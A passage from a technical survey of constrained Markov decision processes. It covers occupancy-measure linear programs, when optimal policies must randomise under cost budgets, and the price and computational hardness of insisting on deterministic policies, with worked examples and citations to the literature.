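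Suppose that at every step, the operator of a working machine can run it normally, for a reward of 1 and no cost, or overload it, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. Overloading breaks the machine permanently, and a broken machine produces no rewards or costs. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 1/2 and the cost budget be 1/2. A policy that overloads a working machine with probability $p$ at each step has an expected discounted cost of $2p/(1+p)$. For $p = 1/2$ this is 2/3, which is more than halfway between the cost of 0 for never overloading and the cost of 1 for overloading at the first step.

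Since the reward and the cost are linear in the occupancies, we can treat the occupancies themselves as unknowns $x(s,a)$ and solve a linear program:

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,b.$$

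The equations are flow constraints. The left side is the share of time spent in $s$, and the right side covers the two ways to get there, starting in $s$ or arriving from another state-action pair. The last line is the budget constraint.

For the working machine, let $x_n$ and $x_o$ be the occupancies of normal running and overloading. The flow constraint is $x_n + x_o = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_n$, which simplifies to $x_n + 2x_o = 1$, and the budget constraint is $x_o \le \tfrac14$. The reward is $2(x_n + 4x_o) = 2 + 4x_o$, so the optimum is $x_o = \tfrac14$ and $x_n = \tfrac12$, with a reward of 3.

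The program chooses the occupancies of all states together, so the shared budget is one more inequality, whereas state-by-state methods cannot handle it. The starting distribution appears in the flow constraints, so changing it can change the solution, as in the Left/Right example.

### Why a stationary policy is enough

The linear program covers policies that use history or time, even though it contains neither, because every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof.

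Take any policy $\pi$, however it depends on the past. The probability of being in state $s$ at time $t+1$ depends only on the probabilities of the state-action pairs at time $t$. Summing over all times with the discount weights shows that $\rho^\pi$ satisfies the flow constraints. Now let $\rho^\pi(s) = \sum_a \rho^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time spent in $s$, and define a stationary policy by division:

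$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho^{\pi}(s,a)}{\rho^{\pi}(s)}.$$

In states with $\rho^\pi(s) = 0$, any action will do. Replacing $\rho^\pi(s',a')$ by $\rho^\pi(s')\,\pi'(a' \mid s')$ in the flow constraints gives

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} \rho^{\pi}(s') \sum_{a'} \pi'(a' \mid s')\,P(s \mid s',a').$$

The state occupancies of $\pi'$ satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution. If two solutions differed by $d(s)$, the starting terms would cancel, and the sum of the absolute values of $d$ would be at most $\gamma$ times itself. Because $\gamma < 1$, that sum must be zero. The two policies therefore spend the same share of time in every state. Since they also choose actions in the same proportions in each state, they have the same reward and cost.

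The argument works for any solution of the linear program, even if we don't already know a policy that produces it. Solving the program and dividing therefore gives a stationary policy that is optimal among all policies, including those with memory. For general state spaces, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* credits the proof to Borkar (1988).

Suppose, for example, that the operator runs the machine normally at the first step and overloads it at the second. This policy depends on time but not on chance. The first step has weight 1/2 and the second 1/4, so the occupancies are $x_n = \tfrac12$ and $x_o = \tfrac14$, the optimum found above. Division gives

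$$\pi'(\text{overload} \mid \text{working}) = \frac{1/4}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac13.$$

A stationary policy that overloads the machine with probability 1/3 at each step also has an expected reward of 3 and an expected cost of 1/2.

It matches the discounted totals but not the probabilities at each step. The overload probability at the first step is 1/3 under one policy and 0 under the other. Matching the probabilities at every step generally requires a policy whose choices also depend on the time step. The Derman–Strauch lemma, which Piunovskiy and Zhang also use, guarantees that such a policy exists.

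### How a cost limit creates randomised corners

The flow constraints and the condition $x \ge 0$ define a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces. A corner is a point that does not lie between two other points of the polytope. Without the budget constraint, its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

A deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner because it can't be an average of two others. If it were, those two could give weight only to state-action pairs that have weight in the average, so their policies would take the same single action in every visited state. Both measures would then equal the original.

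Conversely, a policy that randomises in a state it visits does not give a corner. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, give a formula that splits it. For each action $a$ that the policy uses in state $y$, consider the policy that always takes $a$ in $y$ and otherwise stays the same. The original occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of the new policies, and the weight for action $a$ is

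$$\frac{\text{occupancy of } (y,a) \text{ under the original policy}}{\text{occupancy of } y \text{ under the policy that always takes } a \text{ there}}.$$

For the machine, the weight of overloading is $\tfrac14 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and the weight of normal running is $\tfrac12 / 1 = \tfrac12$, so the policy that overloads with probability 1/3 lies halfway between the two deterministic ones.

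A linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at a corner. Without constraints, every corner represents a deterministic policy, so some deterministic policy is optimal. A cost limit cuts the polytope with a plane and removes everything on one side. If the plane crosses an edge between two of the original corners, the crossing point becomes a new corner, and its policy randomises.

In the two-state problem used earlier to test value iteration and policy iteration, the polytope is equivalent to a square, with one side for each probability of the risky action. Its four corners are the four deterministic policies. The budget allows the part of the square where $(p_1 + p_2)/2 \le b$, and the best policy changes with $b$ as follows:

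| Budget | Best $p_1$ | Best $p_2$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 8 |

With a budget of 0.5, the cut passes through two corners of the square, so randomising did not help in that example. With a budget of 0.3 or 0.7, the cut crosses the edges between corners, and the best policy randomises, but in only one of the two states.

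### How much randomness is needed

Counting the variables shows that this holds in general. If a linear program with $m$ equations and non-negative variables has an optimal solution, it has one with at most $m$ nonzero variables. Here, the $S$ states give $S$ flow constraints, and each of the $K$ cost limits becomes an equation once we add a variable for the unused part of the limit, so there are $S + K$ equations.

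Every state that the policy visits needs at least one action with positive occupancy. If the policy visits all $S$ states, these actions account for $S$ of the nonzero variables, leaving at most $K$. (An unvisited state is left out of the count, along with its flow constraint.) An optimal policy therefore needs at most $K$ more actions in total than a deterministic policy. In a problem with a thousand states and three cost limits, it has to randomise in at most three states. If the policy stays below one of the limits, the variable for the unused budget is also nonzero, so the maximum number of extra actions falls by one.

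The same counting argument applies to other objectives. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) maximises a risk measure that averages over one tail of the reward distribution. Its linear program has at most $S + 2$ independent constraints and one auxiliary variable that must be positive. That leaves at most $S + 1$ nonzero variables for state-action pairs, so at most one state needs two actions.

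The bound holds for long-run averages as well as for discounted totals. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied averages because they had in mind computer and communication systems, which perform so many operations in a short time that discounting hardly matters. They assumed a single cost limit and a state that the process can reach from any other under every deterministic policy. Under these assumptions, either the optimal policy is deterministic or a biased coin toss at every step chooses between two deterministic policies.

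Ross extended the result to $K$ limits on long-run averages in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989). He proved that, for finite unichain problems, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states, and that a linear program can find one. Borkar generalised this to countably many states in *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994). In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), Feinberg and Shwartz proved the bound of $K$ extra actions for discounted problems with countably many states and compact action sets.

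### Drawing one policy at the start

An agent can randomise once, by drawing one of several deterministic policies at the start and following it for the whole run, instead of randomising at every step. The resulting occupancy measure is the average of the policies' occupancy measures, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy, so a suitable choice of policies and probabilities can achieve any point of the polytope. With $K$ cost limits, $K+1$ deterministic policies are enough for an optimal result.

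Denardo and colleagues show that these policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next in only one state. Their algorithm turns a randomised policy into such a sequence. It starts with a deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomised policy uses, gives it the largest weight that the occupancies allow, and subtracts its share of the occupancies. This uses up the occupancy of the chosen action in some state, so the algorithm switches that state to another action and repeats the process with the new policy.

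Matching an arbitrary policy may take one more deterministic policy than matching an optimal one. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) prove that a mixture of $d+1$ deterministic policies can match any policy's expected totals for $d$ reward or cost functions, in processes that end in an absorbing state. With one reward and $K$ costs, that makes $K+2$ policies. An optimal policy needs one fewer because its expected totals lie on the boundary of the achievable set. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also characterise the smallest number that works in a given problem.

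Piunovskiy and Zhang obtain the bound of $K+1$ for undiscounted totals with non-negative costs, even if some policies never reach the absorbing state. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (2011) proves the same bound for long-run averages with general state and action spaces. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens the bound for long-run averages when every state is reachable from every other, by counting only the limits that bind at the optimum and counting limits that duplicate each other once.

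Drawing at the start and randomising at each step give the same expectations, but individual runs can look very different. For the machine, the following three policies all have an expected reward of 3 and an expected cost of 1/2:

| Policy | When the overload happens | Discounted cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| toss a fair coin once, then always or never overload | at the first step in half of all runs, otherwise never | 1 or 0 |
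| overload with probability 1/3 at each step | sooner or later, with probability one | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … |
| run normally once, then overload | at the second step in every run | 1/2 |

All three policies satisfy the constraint in expectation. If the limit of 1/2 had to hold in every run, only the third would be admissible, because the first exceeds the limit in half of all runs and the second in one third of them.

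The initial draw uses a fair coin, but the matching stationary policy overloads with probability 1/3 at each step, because the operator makes many more decisions when the machine is never overloaded. Averaging the action probabilities of the two deterministic policies would give an overload probability of 1/2 and an expected cost of 2/3, which exceeds the budget.

Drawing a policy at the start is easy, and every policy in the mixture is deterministic. But if the operator draws the policy that overloads immediately, the expected cost is then 1, twice the budget. An operator who re-planned at that point with the original budget would reject that policy. This is the same time inconsistency as in Haviv's example, except that the other branches now come from the operator's own random draw.

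### Policies that stop randomising

A stationary policy that randomises in some state must draw again on every visit, so the number of draws in a run may have no upper limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), by Feinberg and Shwartz, introduced optimal policies that avoid this, and their 1996 paper bounds both the randomness and the dependence on time. After a finite number of steps, such a policy is stationary and deterministic. Before that, it may depend on time and may randomise, but with $K$ constraints, randomising adds at most $K$ actions in total across all combinations of time and state. The dependence on time also adds at most $K$ actions.

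With a budget of 0.4 for the machine, the optimal stationary policy overloads with probability 1/4 at each step and may have to draw many times. The operator can instead run the machine normally at the first step, overload it with probability $q$ at the second, and overload it at the third if it still works. The expected cost is

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac14 (1-q) = 0.4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 0.6.$$

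This earns 2.8, the same as the stationary policy, with only one random draw. The timing of the overload brings the cost close to the budget, and the draw makes up the difference. With a budget of exactly 1/2 or 1/4, the right timing uses all of it without any randomness.

Computing such policies is harder than solving the linear program once. The 1996 paper gives an algorithm, and *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) improves it by studying how the optimal stationary policy changes with the budget.

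When rewards and costs are long-run averages, an agent can vary its actions over time without any randomising. Suppose it chooses between working fast and slowly at every step, and its average cost must not exceed 0.4. If it works fast in two of every five steps, its average cost is exactly 0.4 and its average reward is 6.4. Ross proved that a round-robin policy of this type is optimal for finite unichain problems with one constraint. He conjectured the same for a "steering" policy, which depends on the whole history but needs hardly more storage than a deterministic policy.

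### When randomness is unnecessary

If some policy that is optimal without the constraint stays within the budget, the constraint does not lower the best possible reward, and a deterministic policy is optimal. Otherwise, every optimal policy uses the whole budget, as *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves with occupancy measures. If a policy left some budget unused, we could mix in a small share of a policy that is optimal without the constraint. This would raise the reward and, for a small enough share, keep the cost within the budget, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

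A deterministic policy can therefore be optimal under a binding budget only if its cost equals the budget. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so only finitely many budgets can satisfy this condition. For every other binding budget that some policy can meet, all optimal stationary policies randomise. In the two-state problem, a deterministic policy is optimal only for budgets of 0, 0.5, and 1 or more. A deterministic policy is optimal in Haviv's example because the limit of 0.125 is exactly the bad-state frequency of action $a$. With a limit of 0.13, the best policy from $x$ would take $b$ with probability 0.2.

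Randomness in a constrained MDP has a different purpose from exploration, where a learner tries actions at random to find out what they do and can stop once it knows. The agent with the budget of 0.4 still has to randomise even though it already knows every reward and cost.

In a constrained MDP, the agent randomises only to divide the budget in proportions that no deterministic policy can produce. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player randomises because the other player could exploit a predictable choice. A constrained MDP has no opponent who reacts to the policy, so the agent could announce the result of every draw in advance without losing anything.

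### Where stationary policies are not enough

The proof that stationary policies suffice relies on a single discount factor below 1. If the reward and the cost have different discount factors, each policy has two occupancy measures, and dividing each measure's state-action values by its state totals can give two different stationary policies. Feinberg and Shwartz studied this case in a 1995 paper and found optimal policies that are stationary only after some step.

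Long-run averages can cause a similar failure. For a general discount factor $\gamma$, the stationary policy that matches a fair coin at the start overloads the machine with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ at each step. This probability is 1/3 for $\gamma = 0.5$, 1/11 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1/101 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and it tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Without discounting, no stationary policy breaks the machine in exactly half of all runs, because the machine never breaks if the overload probability is zero and eventually breaks if it is positive. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* shows that constrained multichain problems with long-run averages generally require policies that are both randomised and nonstationary, and gives conditions under which a stationary policy is enough.

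The same difficulty arises when the goal concerns what happens infinitely often. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, maximise the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to visiting a second set infinitely often with at least a given probability. For instance, a robot may have to keep servicing certain locations and returning to a charging station. Such goals form the core of omega-regular specifications, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs.

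In one example, an agent can stay in the initial state or leave it. Leaving leads to a target or a forbidden state with equal probability, and the agent must avoid the forbidden state with probability at least 0.9. To reach the target as often as possible, it should leave in 20% of runs, which gets it there in 10% of them. A stationary policy can't do this, because its chance of leaving is the same at every step, so it either never leaves or eventually leaves with probability one. The agent can instead choose at random at the start, with probability 0.8 of always staying and 0.2 of leaving, but it then has to remember its choice.

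A mixture of deterministic stationary policies can fail too. In the second example, one action visits the first set and the other visits the second. A deterministic stationary policy repeats the same action forever, so each run of a mixture visits only one of the sets infinitely often. An agent that alternates between the two actions visits both infinitely often in every run, and only has to remember which set it visited last. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever the problem has a solution, adding one such bit of memory to the state makes some mixture of two deterministic stationary policies optimal. Without the bit, a mixture of two randomised stationary policies is optimal, and the agent only has to remember which of the two it drew.

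## What it costs to insist on a deterministic policy

For most binding budgets, every optimal stationary policy randomises. Many designers would still rather give up some reward than deploy such a policy. How much they give up depends on whether the policy may use a clock or memory. The best deterministic policy can also be much harder to compute than the best randomised one.

### Objections to randomised policies

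*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that rolls a die to decide what each customer sees. Customers may ask who is accountable for the result, whether anyone can reproduce it, and why they saw one page rather than another. In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) add that random behaviour complicates debugging, that medicine tends to reject randomised strategies, and that all copies of a product should have the same design. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) mentions a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that several agents coordinate better if each is predictable.

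Reproducibility is the easiest of these to restore. Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a stored value, the seed. An engineer who keeps the seed can replay every choice, and agents that share a seed can predict one another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* accepts this but maintains that accountability and explanation are still problems.

The operator can explain that the budget covers the expensive option for 40% of customers and that a random draw decides which ones. Some people will find it unacceptable that nothing about a particular customer explains the outcome. But a deterministic policy under a shared budget can be just as hard to justify to the person affected. In Haviv's example, the policy takes the lower-reward action at $y$ because of what happens in chain 1, which the process can no longer enter.

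Another objection is that a randomised policy keeps a safety limit only on average, but this problem comes from constraining the expected cost, and a deterministic policy can have it too. The rover's optimal policy is deterministic, yet it incurs a cost of 10, twice the budget, in half of all runs. If every run must stay within the limit, the designer needs an almost-sure constraint, because removing the random choices does not guarantee this.

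### Replacing randomness with a clock or a counter

Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in an episode, without discounting. Each time, as before, it can work fast (reward 10, cost 1) or slowly (reward 4, cost 0). The budget for the whole episode is 4. An agent that works fast $k$ times earns $40 + 6k$, so no policy within the budget can earn more than 64 on average.

| Policy | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost | Episodes over budget | Expected reward |
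|---|---|---|---|---|
| always slow | 0 | 0 | 0% | 40 |
| fast with probability 0.4 at each step | 4 | 1.5 | 37% | 64 |
| one draw per episode: always fast with probability 0.4, otherwise always slow | 4 | 4.9 | 40% | 64 |
| fast in the first four steps, then slow | 4 | 0 | 0% | 64 |

If the agent sees the same state at every step, a stationary deterministic policy can only be always fast, which incurs a cost of 10, or always slow, which gives up 24 of the 64 units of reward. With a clock, the agent can work fast exactly four times, which gets as much reward as the randomised policies and never exceeds the budget. The loss of 24 in this example therefore comes from requiring the policy to be both deterministic and stationary, not from determinism alone.

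The clock policy is so predictable only because the environment is too. Suppose instead that a job arrives at each step with probability 0.5, and the agent makes a decision only when one arrives. A clock policy that works fast on every job in the first eight steps has an expected cost of 4 and an expected reward of 44, the highest possible under the constraint on expected cost. It makes no random choices, but it exceeds the budget in 36% of episodes, almost as often as the policy that randomised at every step.

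An agent with a counter can work fast on the first four jobs and slowly on the rest. Its cost never exceeds 4, but some episodes have fewer than four jobs and leave part of the budget unused. Keeping to the limit in every episode therefore lowers the expected reward by 1.4, to about 42.6.

A clock or counter cannot completely replace randomness when the budget is not a sum of available costs. With a budget of 4.5 for the original ten decisions, a deterministic policy can work fast only four times and earns 64, while a randomised one earns 67. However long the episode is, the loss is less than 6, the gain from one fast decision. The agent can recover it by working fast four times and tossing a single fair coin at the fifth step, which makes the cost either 4 or 5, with an average of 4.5. The policies in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that eventually stop randomising combine timing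 and chance in the same way.

With only one decision, a deterministic policy has no other step at which to use the remaining budget. If the budget is 0.999, the best deterministic policy earns 4 and the best randomised one earns 9.994. As the budget approaches 1, the gap approaches 6, which is the full difference between the best and the worst policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that restricting the choice to deterministic policies can reduce the reward by this much.

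When decisions continue forever, timing can sometimes use any budget exactly. With a discount factor of 1/2, working fast at successive steps costs 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. To spend a budget of 0.4, the agent can repeat the pattern slow, slow, fast, fast, because

$$\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\right)\left(1 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{16^2} + \cdots\right) = 0.4.$$

The pattern is the budget written in binary. Here it repeats after four steps, but other budgets have longer patterns or ones that never repeat, so the agent needs more memory to follow them. Delgrange and colleagues point out that optimal strategies without randomisation may require arbitrarily large memory, which matters for devices with limited resources. But even a little memory can help a lot. In one of their examples, a deterministic stationary policy reaches each of two targets with probability 0.7, while a deterministic policy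 that behaves differently on its first visit to one state reaches them with probabilities 1 and 0.8.

### Why the best stationary deterministic policy is hard to find

A linear program finds the best randomised policy efficiently, but Feinberg showed in *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best stationary deterministic policy is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

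The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way roads has a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the construction in detail. Each town becomes a state and each road out of it an action. Leaving the starting town earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. A stationary deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a town. If it returns to the start after $m$ steps, it therefore repeats the same loop forever, and with a discount factor of 1/2 its return is

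$$1 + 2^{-m} + 2^{-2m} + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-m}}.$$

With three towns, the possible returns are as follows:

| Route | Return |
|---|---|
| never comes back to the start | 1 |
| loop of three steps | 8/7 |
| loop of two steps | 4/3 |
| loop of one step, on a road from the start to itself | 2 |

A loop of three steps cannot visit another town twice, because the policy would then get stuck in a smaller loop that misses the start. A return of exactly 8/7 therefore means that the policy follows a complete tour. One constraint can require a return of at least 8/7 and another a return of at most 8/7, so an algorithm that could tell whether any deterministic policy satisfies both would solve the tour problem. An algorithm that also maximises the return needs only the upper limit, because the maximum is then 8/7 if a tour exists and at most 1 otherwise.

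Randomising destroys this proof of a tour. Suppose a network has no tour, but one policy never comes back and another follows a loop of two steps. Drawing the first with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7 gives an expected return of

$$\tfrac47 \times 1 + \tfrac37 \times \tfrac43 = \tfrac87.$$

Memory also removes it. If a road leads from the second town back to itself, a policy with memory can go there, stay for one step and return, which takes three steps and avoids the third town.

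But memory does not make deterministic planning easy in general. Delgrange and colleagues prove hardness with a problem in which each run contains only one decision. Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 6 add up to 8. The process moves to one of three states with probabilities 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14, and the agent then chooses between two destinations. A deterministic policy can reach the first destination with probability exactly 8/14 only by choosing it in the states for 3 and 5. If the target were 7, no deterministic policy would work. For an arbitrary list of numbers, deciding whether some of them add up to the target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Encoding it takes only two objectives, one for each destination. A randomised policy can meet the target of 8 by choosing the first destination with probability 8/14 in every state.

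*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves that finding the best deterministic policy is computationally hard even without random transitions. In its construction, an agent passes through a chain of states and decides in each whether to pack an item with a given value and weight. Finding the best deterministic policy then means solving the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The paper states the result for a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. With deterministic transitions and a deterministic policy, that probability is 0 or 1, so the same construction works for an expected or almost-sure constraint.

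*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) also proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a deterministic policy can meet both a reward target and a cost limit, whether or not the decision process has a fixed end. It uses this result to show that it is also hard to solve some games in which one player commits to a strategy first.

Changing the constraint can make it hard to find even an approximately optimal stationary policy. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* proves that when a cost limit applies after every history, this problem is NP-hard for some fixed error tolerances, even when every run ends within four steps.

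### Integer programming

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers can often handle problems of practical size. For a discounted problem, one can add a variable $y(s,a)$ to the linear program over occupancy measures, with a value of 0 or 1, and require

$$\sum_a y(s,a) = 1, \qquad x(s,a) \le y(s,a).$$

The variables $y$ select one action in each state, and the occupancies of all other actions must be zero. Good general solvers exist for the resulting mixed-integer linear program, but they may need exponential time. McMahan cites Dolgov and Durfee (2005) as an example of this approach and describes it as optimal but inefficient.

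Delgrange and colleagues developed such programs for undiscounted totals. The main difficulty comes from groups of states where the process can stay forever. Without discounting, flow that circulates inside such a group can satisfy the flow equations even if the policy never enters it, so the program needs extra conditions to rule this out. They also handle policies with a fixed amount of memory by adding the memory's contents to the state and looking for a stationary policy in the enlarged problem.

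They tested the method on 13 benchmarks with the model checker Storm and the solver Gurobi. It approximated the best trade-offs between the objectives for models with tens of thousands of states. Trying every policy would have been infeasible, since the number of deterministic stationary policies often exceeded $10^{10{,}000}$.

### McMahan's approximation algorithm

McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time for a process with a fixed number of steps $H$. Its policies may depend on time and history, so in the ten-decision problem it could find the policy that works fast four times. McMahan says the result settles a question open since Feinberg's hardness proof, but that proof concerned a more restricted class of deterministic policies, those that are stationary.

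The algorithm first exchanges the roles of reward and cost. Instead of the highest reward within a budget, it looks for the lowest cost at which a policy can earn a given reward. It adds a value demand $v$ to the state, the expected reward that the agent must still earn. In state $s$ with demand $v$, the agent chooses an action $a$ and a demand $v(s')$ for each possible next state such that

$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \ge v.$$

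This is the budget-assignment recursion with rewards in place of costs. In the two-state problem with risky rewards of 10 and 6, the agent can meet an overall demand of 5 by demanding 10 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$, at an expected cost of 0.5. Meeting any higher demand has an expected cost of 1. With a budget of 0.5, the algorithm therefore selects 5, the largest demand the agent can meet within the budget.

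Choosing the demands is a knapsack problem, because each next state contributes some value at some cost. McMahan's algorithm therefore runs a second dynamic program inside each Bellman update. It goes through the next states one at a time and, for each accumulated value, keeps only the combination of demands with the lowest cost. With ten next states, 100 demand levels and 1,000 possible accumulated values, this takes about one million comparisons for each action, whereas trying every combination would take $10^{20}$.

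The number of different values could still grow exponentially, so the algorithm rounds demands and accumulated values down to multiples of

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the permitted loss of reward. Rounding errors accumulate over the next states within each update and over the $H$ steps, and this choice of $\delta$ keeps their total within $\varepsilon$. Rounding a demand down makes it easier to meet, which can only lower the cost. The algorithm does not round the costs themselves, so the policy it returns really does stay within the budget. This is why McMahan puts values in the state: the rounding error then affects the reward and leaves the constraint intact.

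The algorithm either reports correctly that no policy can satisfy the constraint, or returns an admissible deterministic policy whose expected reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best one. For $A$ actions and rewards of size at most $r_{\max}$, the running time is at most proportional to

$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

Such a method is called a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, because its running time is polynomial in both the size of the problem and $1/\varepsilon$. But the bound on that time is enormous even for small problems. With 10 steps, 20 states, 3 actions, rewards up to 10 and $\varepsilon = 1$, it is about $10^{17}$ operations. The bound is a worst case, and McMahan describes a quadratic speed-up, but the result matters more for the theory than as a practical planner.

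The additive guarantee requires $r_{\max}$ to grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. If rewards are non-negative, another version rounds to powers of a number slightly above 1 and guarantees at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best reward. McMahan argues that such assumptions are unavoidable, because otherwise the method would approximate problems that have no efficient approximation.

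The algorithm must also be able to compute the cost backwards in time and, within each step, one next state at a time. Expected costs qualify because they are sums, and the worst-case costs in an almost-sure constraint qualify because they are maxima. The algorithm also handles anytime constraints, which require the cost so far to stay within the limit at every point of every run. It handles only one of these constraints at a time and does not cover limits on the probability of exceeding a budget.

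### Several constraints at once

With two constraints, it can be NP-hard to find any admissible deterministic policy, even one with a poor reward. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore allows small constraint violations. Its algorithm puts budgets in the state instead of value demands, and rounds the budgets up. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best admissible deterministic policy, but may exceed each limit by up to $\varepsilon$.

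The method handles several expected constraints, limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, and mixtures of different types. With $m$ constraints, the bound on the running time contains the factors $H^{6m+1}$, $S^{4m+2}$ and $1/\varepsilon^{3m}$, so it is polynomial only if $m$ is fixed. McMahan proves that some restriction on $m$ is necessary. If the number of constraints grows like a fixed root of the problem's size, even finding a policy that nearly satisfies them all is NP-hard.

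A designer could try to avoid the violation by lowering the budget by $\varepsilon$ beforehand. A randomised policy loses little reward this way, but a deterministic policy can lose all of it. In the two-state problem, lowering the budget from 0.5 to 0.49 reduces the best expected reward of a randomised policy from 5 to 4.9. The best deterministic reward falls from 5 to 0, because the risky action in either state has a cost of 0.5.

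McMahan also extends the method to continuous states by rounding them to a grid. This requires rewards, costs and transition probabilities to change only gradually with the state, and the policy may lose up to $\varepsilon$ in reward as well. In a small experiment on the knapsack problem, he compared the new algorithm with a textbook approximation scheme and with a version that used function approximation. All three achieved high values. The textbook scheme was the slowest but always respected the weight limit. The new algorithm almost always respected it. The version with function approximation was the fastest but violated the limit most.

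### When determinism costs nothing

In some problems with continuous states, a deterministic stationary policy can achieve everything a randomised one can. This holds when the starting distribution and all transition distributions are atomless, meaning that no single state ever has positive probability. Temperatures, positions and stock levels are often modelled with such distributions.

Suppose the agent with one fast-or-slow decision and a budget of 0.4 also sees a temperature reading, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that affects neither reward nor cost. The agent can work fast if the reading is below 0.4 and slowly otherwise. This rule is deterministic and stationary, and it has the same expected reward of 6.4 and expected cost of 0.4 as the best randomised policy, because the random reading replaces the randomness that the agent would otherwise have to generate.

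If the reward does depend on the temperature, the agent can divide the scale into many narrow bands and work fast in the lowest 40% of each. The reward hardly changes within a band, so this gives nearly the same result as working fast with probability 0.4 at every temperature. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that an exact match is possible for one-step problems with finitely many actions. Their proof uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Under this theorem, the totals obtainable from different parts of an atomless space form a convex set, so any average of two obtainable totals is also obtainable.

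Problems with many steps are harder, because changing the action in one region also changes which states the process visits later. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that for every policy there is still a deterministic stationary policy with exactly the same expected discounted total for each of finitely many rewards and costs. Their earlier results had allowed the deterministic policy to depend on time.

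The key step is to show that one deterministic policy can be changed gradually into another without any jump in the expected totals. In the temperature example, as the agent raises the threshold for working fast from 0 to 1, the expected cost rises continuously from 0 to 1 and passes through every possible budget. When there is only one total, such a gradual change shows that deterministic policies can achieve every value between any two they achieve. Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend the argument to several totals by induction.

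Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak apply this theorem in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*. They prove that, under continuity and growth conditions, an atomless problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, even if rewards are unbounded. One example is a machine whose condition lies between 0 (perfect) and 1 (broken). Each month the controller observes the condition and chooses how much to repair, and the next condition has a continuous distribution. Another example is a resource stock that receives a continuously distributed random shock in each period. If the stock evolves without shocks, the atomless theorem does not apply, and they prove only that there is an optimal policy that may mix several deterministic ones, with weights that depend on the state.

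A robot that always starts from the same position also fails the condition, since that position has probability one. The designer could make the problem atomless by adding a fresh random number to the state at every step, but a policy that uses this number to choose actions is effectively randomised.

The deterministic policy matches the randomized one only in expectation, so individual runs are no safer. The temperature rule also explains little if the only reason it gives for the agent working slowly is that an irrelevant reading was 0.41. And the theorem proves that a suitable policy exists but doesn't provide an efficient way to find it.

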